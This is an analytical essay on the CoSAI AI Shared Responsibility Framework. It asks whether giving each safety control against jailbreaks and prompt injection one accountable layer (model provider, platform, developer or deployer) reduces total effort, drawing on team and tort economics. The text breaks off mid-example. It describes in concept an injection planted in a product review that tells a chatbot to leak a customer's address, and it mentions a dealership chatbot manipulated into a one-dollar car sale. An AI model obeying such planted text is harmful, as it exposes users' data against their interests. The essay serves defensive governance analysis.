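# Does making one layer accountable for each AI safety control reduce total safety effort?

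## The layers of an AI product and the rule of one accountable party

A product built on a large language model is usually the work of several companies. One trains the model, another runs it on its servers and sells access, and a third writes the application that people use. A fourth may buy that application and offer it to its own customers. Each party is a layer of the product, and each can use controls, which are specific safeguards against harm, such as a filter on incoming text or a limit on which records a program can open.

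In May 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, proposed a rule for dividing controls among layers. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) calls for "exactly one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps". The accountable party must answer for a control, whether or not it does the work itself. CoSAI wants to end a familiar dispute, which its *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) describes. After an incident, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant, the application team blames the model's limits, and the repair is delayed.

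Several layers can often stop the same attack. The worry about this rule is that companies not accountable for stopping it may leave the job to the one that is, and the layers together may do less than they did when nobody knew whose job it was. The question is whether this happens to defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, two attacks that more than one layer can resist.

### One chatbot and its layers

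Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a furniture retailer's website about a late delivery. The application adds to the question the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), text from the retailer's help pages and product reviews, and perhaps the customer's order record. It sends all of this to a platform, which passes it to the model. The answer comes back along the same route.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety rules forbid, and the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them against the interest of the user or operator. For example, someone might plant a sentence in a product review telling the assistant to send the customer's address to an outside site. The customer has done nothing wrong and may never see the sentence. The attack is possible because the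 model receives both instructions and reviews as text, with no reliable marker to distinguish them.

The model provider can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and to distrust instructions that appear in retrieved text. This training affects every product built on the model, but the provider does not know that this chatbot can open order records. The platform provider can screen inputs and outputs. In its guidance on shared responsibility for AI, Microsoft calls for a safety system at this layer that covers many kinds of harmful inputs and outputs, including jailbreaks. The platform provider can also isolate each tenant's processes from those of other tenants, which limits how far a successful attack spreads.

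The application developer knows what the chatbot is for, so it has options that the others lack. It can check inputs, separate retrieved text from instructions and inspect answers before the customer sees them. It also decides what the model can access. If the order-lookup tool returns only the signed-in customer's records, an injected command to fetch someone else's fails even when the model obeys it. Limiting access does little against a jailbreak whose harm lies in the text of the answer, so preventing that harm depends more on refusal training and filters. Microsoft wants a second safety system at the application layer to inspect the content that goes into the prompt and the traffic with plugins and data connectors. Two layers can therefore run similar filters on overlapping text.

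### The CoSAI framework

Adkins and Venables (2024), then security executives at Google, announced the coalition that July in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. ITPro's *Transparency is “vital” in big tech’s new coalition on AI safety* listed Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among the participants. The coalition's governing board approved version 1.0 of the framework on 26 May 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance, not a formal standard, and carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of every member.

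The framework extends older three-layer cloud models to five layers:

- AI Business and Usage: governance, regulatory compliance and the rules for using the system.
- AI Information: data, including what an AI agent (a system that takes actions through tools) may retrieve and keep.
- AI Application: the software that integrates the model, with its safety systems and data connections.
- AI Platform: the services and infrastructure that host and run models.
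- AI Model Provider: the training, testing and documentation of the model itself.

Every product has the same layers, but the companies that fill them vary. A firm that sells a finished assistant built on its own model may fill nearly all of them. The retailer's case involves at least four parties, and a fifth if the developer uses an "agentic provider", which supplies the software that lets a model plan and use tools.

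Within a layer, CoSAI marks each party's part in an activity as accountable, responsible, support or not involved. It never defines these terms, but they follow the usual RACI convention of project management (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed). *RACI Matrix*, an online guide to roles in AI projects, describes the responsible party as the one that does the work, and allows several responsible parties but only one accountable party. For human override, for example, CoSAI makes application developers "responsible" for building the mechanism by which a person can halt an agent. The organisation that deploys the agent is "accountable" for setting the policy for using that mechanism and training its staff. A supporting party helps but has neither duty.

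These are the framework's assignments for the activities that bear most closely on the two attacks:

| Activity | Model provider | Platform provider | Agentic provider | Application developer | End user or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support | Support | Not involved |
| Content filtering and moderation | Accountable | Support | Support | Support | Responsible |
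| Application safety systems | Support | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Plugins and data connections | Support | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Identity and access management | Not involved | Responsible | Support | Support | Accountable |

Each row has one accountable party, as the principle requires. How much overlap this removes depends on what counts as one activity. The model provider is accountable for content filtering, but the framework's description of the application developer also includes "input validation and output filtering", and the company that serves the model has to validate inputs and monitor outputs. If these are three activities, each can have its own accountable party and all three filters stay in place, but if they are one activity, a single company is accountable and the others only have supporting roles. CoSAI doesn't explain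 how to count activities, and it states the principle in two ways, once as one accountable party per "activity" and once as one per "component".

### An injection with four accountable parties

The framework includes a worked example similar to the retailer's chatbot, in which a prompt injection gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides responsibility for the incident as follows.

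The model provider is accountable for the base model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card, its published description. The platform provider answers for infrastructure protections that contain the damage, such as tenant isolation. The application developer answers for guardrails, input validation and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The deploying organisation had to classify that data, define what the chatbot could reach, and maintain incident procedures. Investigators would then ask which layer's controls failed and who must repair each one, instead of looking for a single culprit.

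So "one accountable party" does not mean that one company owns the problem of prompt injection. It is easy to run together three arrangements that differ a good deal in practice:

- One owner for each control. The developer answers for the limits on the order-lookup tool and the model provider for the model's resistance to planted instructions. An injection that defeats both leaves two parties with something to answer for.
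- One owner for a type of attack. If the developer owned prompt injection as such, it would have to answer for every successful injection, including one that exploited a weakness in the model which the developer could neither see nor mend.
- One payer for the loss. Here a law or contract sends the bill to a particular party. That duty to pay is liability, and an accountable party may have none.

CoSAI requires only that accountability be assigned control by control. An appendix includes a sample prompt for asking an AI assistant to identify the "primary risk owner" for each type of attack, including prompt injection, but the prompt also covers shared risk owners and the owners of individual controls.

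Liability can fall in a place that no matrix of controls would predict. CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay $812.02. The passenger's claim succeeded against the company that had deployed the chatbot, and the tribunal did not need a chart of who owned which safeguard. (The case involved a plain error and no attack.)

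### Departures from the rule

CoSAI does not apply the rule of one accountable party consistently. Its table of duties by type of cloud service marks many of the customer's cells "Shared", which the legend explains as both parties having "defined, complementary obligations". Read charitably, this could mean two activities with one owner each. *CoSAI Wizards*, a companion tool based on draft version 0.7, suggests another reading, because its legend reserves "primary" for the accountable owner and uses "shared" for responsible and supporting parties. Neither reading makes every cell consistent with the rule, because in several places the table gives the customer full accountability for a layer that it also marks as owned and operated by the provider.

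One "Shared" cell matters more than the rest for prompt injection. It is in a separate table that assigns accountability for each kind of text that reaches the model. The customer is accountable for what users type, and the model provider for built-in safety prompts. Accountability for retrieved documents depends on the service. It falls to the customer on raw infrastructure and to the application developer in a finished product. For a managed platform, where a customer builds its own application from the provider's parts, the cell is marked only "Shared". The planted review reaches the furniture retailer's model as a retrieved document, so on a managed platform the framework makes no single party accountable for the hostile text.

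CoSAI openly departs from the rule of one accountable party for highly autonomous agents. It grades agents from L0, which only provide information, to L5, which make decisions across domains with human review only afterwards. The user or organisation has primary accountability for what the agent does at L0 and L1, and the application developer has it at L2 and L3. At L4 and L5 the agentic provider has "shared accountability with the application developer", and at L5 CoSAI advises organisations to demand accountability clauses in the provider's contract. The framework's list of required evidence also names two accountable parties for three of the five layers, though this could be consistent with the rule, since a layer contains many activities.

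The framework also sets no penalty for a party that neglects its control. It "does not define consequences for accountability failures" and leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy. CoSAI urges organisations to settle consequences in the contract at each boundary between layers. Two companies could therefore adopt identical matrices but have quite different incentives to spend money on safety, depending on their contracts.

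### Two other ways to divide the work

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, starts with a list of controls and assigns the same control to several parties. Its AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with separate guidelines for five roles: cloud, model, orchestration and application providers, and the AI customer (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). One control, AIS-15, requires mechanisms that let a model distinguish user instructions from data and system instructions, which is a direct defence against prompt injection. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) applies the shared guidance on AIS-15 to all four kinds of provider. The application provider is responsible for tagging user input and using standard templates before it passes text onward.

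Another control in the same matrix calls for organisations to set out "the shared ownership" of all the controls. The Alliance still wants named owners inside each company, and it asks application providers to draw clear boundaries between the security of components and that of the integrated system, with the stated aim of preventing gaps in coverage. CoSAI is also concerned about gaps, but the reason it gives for its principle is to prevent overlaps. If a defence sometimes fails, though, a second layer doing similar work may be worth having.

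Microsoft uses three layers (platform, application and usage) and a looser principle, that security responsibilities "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks". The customer's share therefore depends on the type of service. According to Microsoft's *AI security and Zero Trust*, a customer that brings its own model to rented infrastructure manages the security of the model, data and application. A customer that builds on Microsoft's managed AI platform secures its custom application and how it is used, while Microsoft provides many embedded controls. A customer that buys a finished assistant still manages how its people use the service and secures the data they put in. Microsoft recommends that organisations begin with finished products, because these leave them the least to secure. It does not ask for a sole accountable party, and its safety systems at the platform and application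 layers can both act on the same attack.

### Total effort and how efforts combine

Total effort is what all layers together spend on preventing a harm, in money, staff time or lost convenience. Lost convenience is included because a filter that blocks honest customers is a burden even if the software is free. Underinvestment means that one more unit of effort would prevent more loss, counted across everyone affected, than the layers would spend on it.

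The phrase "for everyone" in that definition means counting the costs and benefits to all parties, not just the one buying the control. Suppose one more filter would cost the retailer's developer $10,000 a year and prevent $30,000 of expected losses, of which $6,000 would have fallen on the developer and the rest on the retailer and its customers. Together they would gain $20,000 from the filter, but the developer would lose $4,000 by buying it. If the developer doesn't buy it for that reason and nobody else pays, there is underinvestment. However, a fall in total effort is not always a loss. Where two layers run nearly identical filters on the same text, dropping one may save money and give up very little protection.

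How much protection a given total buys depends on how the separate efforts combine. Three simple rules mark out the possibilities.

Under the additive rule, protection depends on the sum of the layers' efforts. An extra hour of adversarial testing by the model provider does as much good as an extra hour by the developer, so either can make up for the other's neglect.

Under the weakest-link rule, protection equals the lowest effort made by any layer. An attacker who can choose where to strike targets the layer that makes the least effort, so extra effort by the others adds no protection until that layer improves.

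Under the best-shot rule, protection equals the highest effort any layer makes. If the developer's limit on record access stops a theft, weaker attempts by the model and platform providers to stop it add nothing.

Under each rule, a layer has a different reason to do less when another layer is accountable, and more than one rule may apply to the same chatbot. For example, a strict limit on record access can come close to a best shot against the theft of customer data, where protection depends on the strongest single control, but it does nothing to stop a user from getting forbidden instructions out of the model.

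## The case for giving each control one owner

Supporters of CoSAI's rule want each company to know which controls it must maintain, so that the layers do different jobs well. They don't want fewer companies working on safety. BSA (2025), a software trade group, makes a similar case about AI legislation. It warns that unclear roles can burden one party unfairly or let another escape accountability, and argues that clear obligations let each company manage its own risks and design "complementary safety measures".

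*An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) applies the rule more strictly than CoSAI's own tables do and does not accept "shared" as a final answer. Where two companies contribute to a safeguard, that would mean dividing the work until each part has one owner.

### Work that nobody owns

Someone has to retest the limit on the furniture retailer's order-lookup tool whenever the retailer adds a field to its records or the developer connects a new tool. Each company may assume that the other does this, the developer because the records belong to the retailer, and the retailer because the developer wrote the tool. If neither has budgeted for the retest or assigned it to an employee, it doesn't happen, even though both would agree that it matters.

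After a leak, the same uncertainty delays the repair while each company blames the next. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) describes an auditor who cannot tell which of the four parties that touched a system is accountable. CoSAI (2026) adds that responses to injections often stall because nobody has clear authority to detect, contain and repair the problem across several companies. A named owner can start the repair before anyone settles who was at fault.

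CoSAI's evidence is anecdotal. It says nobody at Air Canada was clearly responsible for what the chatbot could promise. Its other case is a car dealership where nobody had decided who would set the chatbot's limits and check them. Within days of the chatbot's launch, customers manipulated it into agreeing to sell a new Chevy Tahoe for one dollar. In both cases, the gap CoSAI describes was inside the company that deployed the chatbot, so they are better evidence for naming an owner within a firm than for dividing controls among firms.

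The argument also shows only that a control needs at least one owner. If two companies had written duties to test the same limit, both would have the job on their lists, so the case against a second owner needs a different argument.

### Effort that a customer can measure

A second owner makes it harder to tell who did the work. Suppose the platform provider and the developer jointly own a filter, and the retailer sees only how many planted instructions get past it. If the number rises, either company may have neglected its part, or the attackers may have improved. The retailer cannot tell which company to reward or penalise, and both companies know this when they set their budgets. If the developer alone owns the filter, the number reflects the developer's effort and some luck. The retailer can tie a fee or a contract renewal to that number, and an auditor knows whose test records to request.

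The economist Kenneth Corts describes the same advantage inside firms. In *Teams versus individual accountability* (2007), he explains that workers whose pay depends only on their own results don't have to bet on a colleague's ability or motivation. A developer might likewise refuse a contract that reduced its fee whenever the platform provider cut corners.

CoSAI is thinking mainly of auditors. A hospital with an AI diagnostic tool, for example, must be able to show the US Food and Drug Administration who validated the tool's outputs before use, and what process they followed when the underlying model changed. Security Boulevard calls for something like the SOC reports common in cloud computing, in which an independent auditor examines a service company's controls for the benefit of its customers.

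However, sole accountability makes effort visible only where someone can measure a control separately from the controls around it. The limit on order records is easy to test. A tester signs in as one customer, asks for another's order, and sees whether the tool returns it. The model's resistance to injection is harder to judge. A tester can try planted instructions on the bare model, but a leak from the finished chatbot could mean either that the model was weak or that the developer failed to mark the product review as untrusted text. A count of incidents doesn't distinguish between these causes.

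### Holmstrom and Milgrom on joint responsibility

The economics of job design offers a formal argument for single owners that does not depend on better measurement. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. They believed they were the first in research on incentives to formally derive "the principle of unity of responsibility", which gives each task one owner.

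In their model, each task's measured result depends on the total attention the two workers give the task, plus a random error. The employer can pay each worker a commission on each result. The workers are jointly responsible for a task if both receive a commission on it, and one is solely responsible if only that worker does. According to their Proposition 5, joint responsibility for any task is "never optimal" in this model.

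An employer who pays two people a commission on the same result has to compensate both of them for the same uncertainty. The result contains a random error, so a commission makes a worker's income uncertain, and a worker who dislikes uncertainty needs extra pay to accept it. That extra pay is ½rα²σ², where α is the commission rate, σ² is the variance of the error and r measures how strongly the worker dislikes risk.

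The proof rearranges the work without changing its amount. Suppose two controls each need ten hours a week, and two companies share both, each spending five hours on each control. Each company earns a commission on each control's result, and each of these four commissions carries a risk cost of $1,000, for a total of $4,000. If each company instead takes one control, each still works ten hours and each control still gets ten. An extra hour is no more burdensome than before, so the old commission rate still induces the same work. But there are now only two commissions, so the total risk cost falls to $2,000.

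The proof holds total attention to every task constant, so Proposition 5 shows that sole responsibility gets the same effort for less money. An employer might spend the saving on more effort, but the proposition does not show this. As the worry about sole accountability predicts, the worker without the commission stops working on the task altogether. This does no harm in the model because the owner takes over exactly the hours that the other worker gives up.

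That happy result depends on several assumptions, and some of them fit AI products badly:

- The workers' efforts are perfect substitutes, as under the additive rule. An hour of the model provider's training would have to do as much for a control as an hour of the developer's coding.
- One employer sets the pay of both workers. The retailer may have a contract only with the developer, which in turn pays the platform provider.
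- Tasks are small, and the employer can group them freely. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that neither assumption is attractive. With larger tasks of unequal size, the need to even out workloads could reverse some of their conclusions.
- Errors in measuring different tasks are independent. A new attack technique could worsen the results of many controls at once.
- Tasks compete for a worker's attention and never make one another easier, and each worker keeps the same tasks permanently.
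- Bearing risk is costly. A large company may care little about the risk in one contract, although Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a similar cost can arise without any dislike of risk, when the employer cannot observe the full benefit of the work.

They call this part of their analysis "merely a first pass". They also define responsibility as pay that varies with the result, whereas CoSAI's framework attaches no consequences to accountability. The proposition therefore applies to an accountable party only if a contract or law puts that party's money at stake.

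Their next result is that the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. Strong commissions on the easily measured tasks then can't draw attention away from the others, because a different person does those. This fits a division in which the developer owns the limit on order records and the model provider owns resistance to injection. However, the worker with the hard-to-measure tasks should also receive weaker incentives, which is a problem for anyone who hopes ownership will put the model provider under strong financial pressure.

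Corts reached a different conclusion about accountability by changing what the employer can measure. In his example, sales to a customer depend on both selling and customer care, but the employer sees only the sales. If one salesperson handles everything for a customer, the employer has to use a single commission rate to encourage both kinds of effort. Alternatively, one employee can sell to two customers while another looks after both, with each paid on the sales to both customers. The employer can then set a separate commission rate for each kind of effort, but each employee bears more risk.

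Suppose the two kinds of effort are equally valuable, but one counts twice as much in the sales figure. If the workers don't mind risk, Corts's formulas give a net gain of 1.8 units with individual accountability and 2.0 with team accountability. Individual accountability does better when workers dislike risk and the sales figure weights both kinds of effort in proportion to their value.

Each task in Corts's team still has one person doing it, but the two workers share accountability for the outcome. With the chatbot, the developer would own the limit on records, the model provider would own the model's resistance to injection, and both would lose money if customer data leaked. CoSAI's rule allows this arrangement. Corts's result is a stronger objection to making one company answer for prompt injection as a whole than to giving each control one owner.

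### The least-cost avoider

Legal scholars have a separate argument for putting a loss on one party. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) take efficiency to mean minimizing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. For accidents and pollution, this suggests putting the loss on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. That party will then pay for prevention only if it costs less than the expected loss.

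When a car hits a pedestrian, either of them could have prevented the accident, usually at different costs. Asking who caused it doesn't identify who could have prevented it at lower cost. Under the economist's rule, as given in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005), the pedestrian should bear the loss if he could have prevented it at lower cost, and otherwise the driver should.

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of their article on strict liability, show how prevention can fall to the party for whom it is more expensive. An accident would cost $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 or the victim for $50. The law denies compensation to any victim who could have prevented the accident for less than the harm it would cause. The injurer may then skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim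 will either spend $50 or lose in court. If the victim spends the $50, total effort is ten times what it would have been had the injurer acted, with no gain in safety.

Calabresi and Hirschoff would have a court ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of preventing it, and to act on that comparison. If one party knows more but another has more power to act, the court has to weigh the two advantages.

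The developer can probably limit the chatbot's access to data with the least effort. It writes the order-lookup tool, which already has the signed-in customer's identity, so the limit may take only a few lines of code. The model provider would have to train the model to refuse requests for other people's records in products it has never seen, and training could not guarantee a refusal. The platform provider can separate tenants' data, but the retailer's customers are all in one tenant's database. CoSAI's worked example also assigns data access controls to the developer. Its table of activities, however, makes the deploying organisation accountable for identity and access management. That assignment suits a firm that runs its own permissions system better than a retailer that bought a finished chatbot.

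The model provider is better placed to make the model resist injected text, because it can change the model once for every product. If it spent $5 million on this training and 50,000 products used the model, the cost would be $100 per product. A developer that spent $20,000 training its own copy would pay 200 times as much, and might have to repeat the work when the next version came out. These figures are invented. CoSAI gives no costs for any layer in its case for the framework, so a company applying the test has to estimate the costs itself.

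The developer still has easy ways to help. It knows which part of the prompt came from a product review and can label that part as untrusted before sending the prompt to the model. Labeling is a separate control with a different least-cost avoider. The argument therefore supports giving each control one owner, but not making either company answer for every successful injection.

When nobody knows who the least-cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the loss on the party that can most cheaply persuade that avoider to act. A developer that has contracts with both the model provider and the retailer might qualify, since it could pay the provider for better training or require the retailer to remove sensitive records.

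### Savings from doing less

The least-cost avoider rule also saves money by stopping two parties from paying for the same protection. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, credit it with preventing wasteful care by the party with higher costs or, even worse, by both parties. They are describing cases where one party's precaution makes the other's unnecessary. If two barges are on course to collide, for example, only one needs to turn. They contrast these cases with joint care, where one party's precaution makes the other's more productive.

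A strict control in one layer can make a control in another unnecessary. If an order-lookup tool returns only the signed-in customer's orders, a filter that detects requests for other customers' orders adds little protection. If the platform provider drops that filter, total effort falls and the records are as safe as before. Its engineers can then work on isolating tenants, which no other layer can do as easily.

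General-purpose filters are a harder case. Suppose attacks on the chatbot would cost everyone affected a total of $100,000 a year with no filter. The platform provider and the developer can each run a filter that costs $8,000 a year and prevents 90% of these losses. With one filter, the remaining losses are $10,000 and the total cost is $18,000. If the second filter misses exactly the same attacks, it raises the total to $26,000 without preventing any more losses, so removing it saves $8,000 a year.

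But if the second filter stops 90% of what the first one misses, losses fall to $1,000 and the total cost is $17,000, so both filters are worth having. With these numbers, the second filter is worth its price only if it stops more than 80% of the losses that get past the first. The threshold is higher if each filter also blocks some honest customers, since two filters will usually turn away more of them than one.

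Supporters of sole accountability therefore have to show that the effort a layer gives up was mostly duplicate effort. Their case also depends on the companies knowing who can act most cheaply. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that the rule can leave both parties taking too little care when neither knows the other's costs. Cirace (1992), in *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability*, argues that when it is unclear who should act and prevention is cheap, it is efficient for people to take more than the usual care, as defensive drivers do.

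## The case that sole accountability weakens the other layers

The argument against sole accountability is that companies that bear none of the cost of a failure have less financial reason to prevent it. If the furniture retailer's developer alone must pay for leaked customer data, the model provider saves nothing by training its model to resist planted instructions. The developer may work harder, but it cannot retrain the model. Economists have developed similar arguments for teams that share one result and for accidents that two parties can help prevent.

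### Teams that share one result

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, examined groups in which members can see what the group produces but not how hard the others work. A member who works an extra hour gives up the whole hour but receives only part of what it produces. Each member therefore has a reason to free ride, that is, to do less because the others' effort already provides some of the benefit.

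*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a careful proof of the central result. Each member of a team chooses how much effort to make and bears the cost of that effort. The team's earnings rise with everyone's effort, and a sharing rule pays each member an amount that depends only on those earnings. The payments must always add up to the total earned, which economists call budget balance. The efficient efforts are those that maximise the team's earnings minus everyone's costs. The theorem states that in a team of two or more, no sharing rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium. If everyone made the efficient effort, at least one member could gain by changing their effort alone.

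The proof is short when pay changes smoothly with the team's earnings. Efficiency requires each member to work until the last bit of effort costs them as much as it adds to the team's earnings, but self-interested members stop when it costs as much as it adds to their own pay. These points coincide only if every member receives the whole of each extra dollar the team earns, which is impossible because the members have to share that dollar.

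Border also covers rules under which pay jumps. If earnings fall by a dollar, nobody knows who slacked off, so the rule has to cut every member's pay by enough to deter each of them. With two members, those cuts total about two dollars, but the team has lost only one.

For the chatbot, the joint result is the loss that the layers prevent. If the developer and the model provider split the cost of every leak equally, each saves 50 cents by preventing a dollar of loss. If the developer pays the whole cost, it saves the full dollar and the provider saves nothing. Sole accountability is the division in which one share is 100% and the other is zero. Neither division gives both companies the full return on their effort, so the theorem doesn't show that sharing is better than sole accountability.

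Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who can pay the members less than they produce. Suppose the two companies could prevent $200,000 of losses a year by spending $50,000 each. The retailer promises each of them $60,000 if they prevent the full amount, and nothing if they fall short. Each company then earns $10,000 if both do their part, but loses its whole fee if it does slightly less. However, if each expects the other to do nothing, neither has a reason to start. Holmstrom thought this gave firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers an advantage over partnerships that distribute everything among their members.

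Rasmusen points out that the scheme needs an outsider because a team that had promised to throw away its output unless it reached 100 units would probably not do so after producing 99, whereas an outsider would be happy to keep the forfeited money. He also shows that the scheme works because even slight slacking makes the team certain to miss its target. If luck also affects the result, or the members are unsure where the target lies, free riding returns. Losses from prompt injection depend heavily on who attacks and with what technique, so the retailer's two suppliers could do all the agreed work and still lose their fees.

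Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that when team members dislike risk, the outsider's scheme no longer brings out the best effort in every case. A "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one after a poor result, can bring out that effort in more situations than any other contract that balances the budget. A developer and a model provider seem unlikely to sign such a contract.

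Better measurement is a more practical solution. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a budget-balanced scheme can almost always produce efficient effort if the number of separately measured results exceeds the total number of kinds of effort divided by one less than the number of members. Two companies that each choose one kind of effort would need at least three measurements, while three such companies would need only two. For the chatbot, the retailer might measure how often the bare model obeys planted instructions, how many planted instructions reach the model, and how many lead to a leak. Supporters of single owners also want separate measurements, but here the measurements would let several companies share one loss without slacking.

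### Parties that someone else protects from loss

In accident law, the two parties are usually an injurer and a victim. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits the basic results to a 1973 article by Brown. The injurer spends x on care and the victim spends y. An accident causes harm h and has probability p(x, y), which falls as either takes more care. The socially best levels of care minimise the total cost, x + y + p(x, y)h.

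If the injurer must pay for every accident, however careful it was, it weighs its spending on care against the full harm, as society would want. The victim is fully compensated, so its only remaining cost is y, its own spending on care, and it sets y to zero. If nobody has to compensate the victim, the victim takes proper care, and the injurer takes none because it loses nothing when an accident happens.

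One example in the textbook chapter *An Economic Theory of Tort Law* is software failure, where the maker can design the software better and the user can back up the data. If the maker had to pay in full for every lost file, the user would have no financial reason to make backups. If they split the loss, each would escape part of the cost and take too little care. The chapter calls this the "paradox of compensation". A rule that makes a party pay only if its care fell below a set standard can resolve the paradox, provided courts know the right standard.

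*The Color of Law* (2013) credits Cooter with extending Brown's model from accidents to contracts and property. In *Unity in tort, contract, and property*, Cooter counts any action that reduces harm as a precaution, including relying less on someone else's promise. The retailer can take such precautions by keeping home addresses out of the records the chatbot reads, or by not connecting the chatbot to the order database. If a contract made the developer repay every cost of a leak, the retailer would have no financial reason to do either. It would still care about anything the payment left out, such as customers who never came back.

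In an AI product, the retailer might stop taking care because the developer compensates it, and the model provider might stop because it neither suffers the loss nor pays for it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply this reasoning to data suppliers, model providers, developers, deployers and human supervisors. They argue that when more than one of these parties could help prevent a loss, any party that isn't liable will tend to spend too little on prevention. In their example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to the loss, but the designer of the retrieval system that caused the error is not. They base their argument on the theory of accident law and do not measure how much any party invests.

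This reasoning also exposes a weakness in the argument for putting a loss on the least-cost avoider. As Shavell notes, that argument assumes that either party can prevent the accident alone with a fixed amount of care. The limit on the order-lookup tool nearly meets this condition, but training a model to resist planted instructions and adding a filter each only make an attack less likely to succeed. When two partial precautions are both worth taking, a rule that motivates only the least-cost avoider loses the other party's precaution.

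A result in Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) resembles Holmstrom's theorem. The paper considers how much people engage in a risky activity as well as how carefully they do it. Drivers choose how many miles to drive, and pedestrians choose how many to walk. To choose these amounts correctly, drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear all the accident losses. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can achieve this. For AI products, the level of activity might be the number of databases a retailer connects to its chatbot, or the number of products for which a provider sells access to its model.

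Injurers could instead pay the state for the harm they cause while victims bear their own losses. Shavell notes in a later survey that both would then choose the right amounts of care and activity. As with Holmstrom's outsider, this works because the parties together bear more than the loss.

### An example with two layers

Suppose each unit of effort by the developer or the model provider prevents $10,000 of losses a year, whatever the other company does (the additive rule). Each company makes its easiest improvements first, so later units cost more. A company that makes x units of effort spends x²/2 thousand dollars in total, so its tenth unit costs $9,500 and its eleventh costs $10,500.

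The best outcome is for each company to stop at ten units. Together they then prevent $200,000 of losses and spend $100,000, a net gain of $100,000. Left to itself, each company adds units until the next one would cost more than it would save that company.

The table gives the results for several ways of dividing the loss. The first three columns of numbers are for two companies with equal costs. In the last three, each level of effort costs the provider twice as much, so x units cost it x² thousand dollars. Dollar amounts are in thousands.

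| Who pays for losses | Units, equal costs | Spending | Net gain | Units, provider's costs doubled | Spending | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays everything | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Provider pays everything | 10 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Each pays half | 10 | 25 | 75 | 7.5 | 18.8 | 56.3 |
| Developer pays two-thirds, provider one-third | 10 | 27.8 | 72.2 | 8.3 | 25 | 58.3 |
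| Each pays the full loss | 20 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 75 | 75 |

With equal costs, moving from an even split of liability to sole liability on the developer cuts the provider's effort from five units to zero and raises the developer's from five to ten. Total effort stays the same, so customers are as safe as before. The change is wasteful because the developer's five extra units cost $37,500, while the provider's five units that they replace cost only $12,500. Total spending doubles, and the net gain falls from $75,000 to $50,000.

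In this example, sole liability weakens the other layer, as its critics predict, but total effort stays the same when measured in units and doubles when measured in money.

Total effort is an even poorer guide when costs are unequal. If the provider's costs are twice the developer's, making the developer bear the whole loss produces ten units of effort and a net gain of $50,000. The best split, with two-thirds of the loss on the developer and one-third on the provider, produces only 8.3 units but a net gain of $58,300. It prevents about $17,000 less in losses but saves $25,000 in spending.

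Choosing the wrong sole payer is the costlier mistake. If the provider pays for everything when its costs are double the other company's, it makes five units of effort and the net gain is $25,000, less than half the gain from an even split. A retailer that can't tell which company has the lower costs might therefore prefer a split.

Making each company pay the full loss gives the best result in both cases, but the two companies would together pay two dollars for every dollar of harm. If the customers received both payments, they would profit from leaks and have less reason to protect themselves, so the second dollar would have to go elsewhere, perhaps to the state. The companies would also save two dollars for each dollar of harm they hid.

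The advantage of splitting the work depends on every layer having some cheap improvements to make. If each unit cost the developer $4,000 and the provider $6,000, no matter how many they had already made, the developer should do all the work, and the least-cost avoider rule would be right. Real layers probably lie between these cases. A developer's first few hours spent marking retrieved text as untrusted are likely to do more good than its hundredth hour spent adjusting a filter, and the same is probably true of a provider's training.

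### A safety requirement that backfires

In the example above, the provider stops making an effort because it no longer pays for losses, not in response to anything the developer does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a requirement on one company can also give the other a new opportunity to cut its own effort. In the paper's terms, a requirement backfires if the finished product is less safe than it would have been without the requirement.

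Their model has a "generalist", which creates a general-purpose AI model, and a "domain specialist", which adapts it for a particular use. These correspond to the model provider and the application developer. In the simplest version safety is a single number, and the events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, or floors: θ_G for the provider's model and θ_D for the developer's finished product.
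2. The companies bargain over δ, the provider's share of the revenue.
3. The provider brings the model to a safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
4. The developer raises the safety level to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)².
5. The product earns revenue of rβ₁, which the companies divide as agreed.

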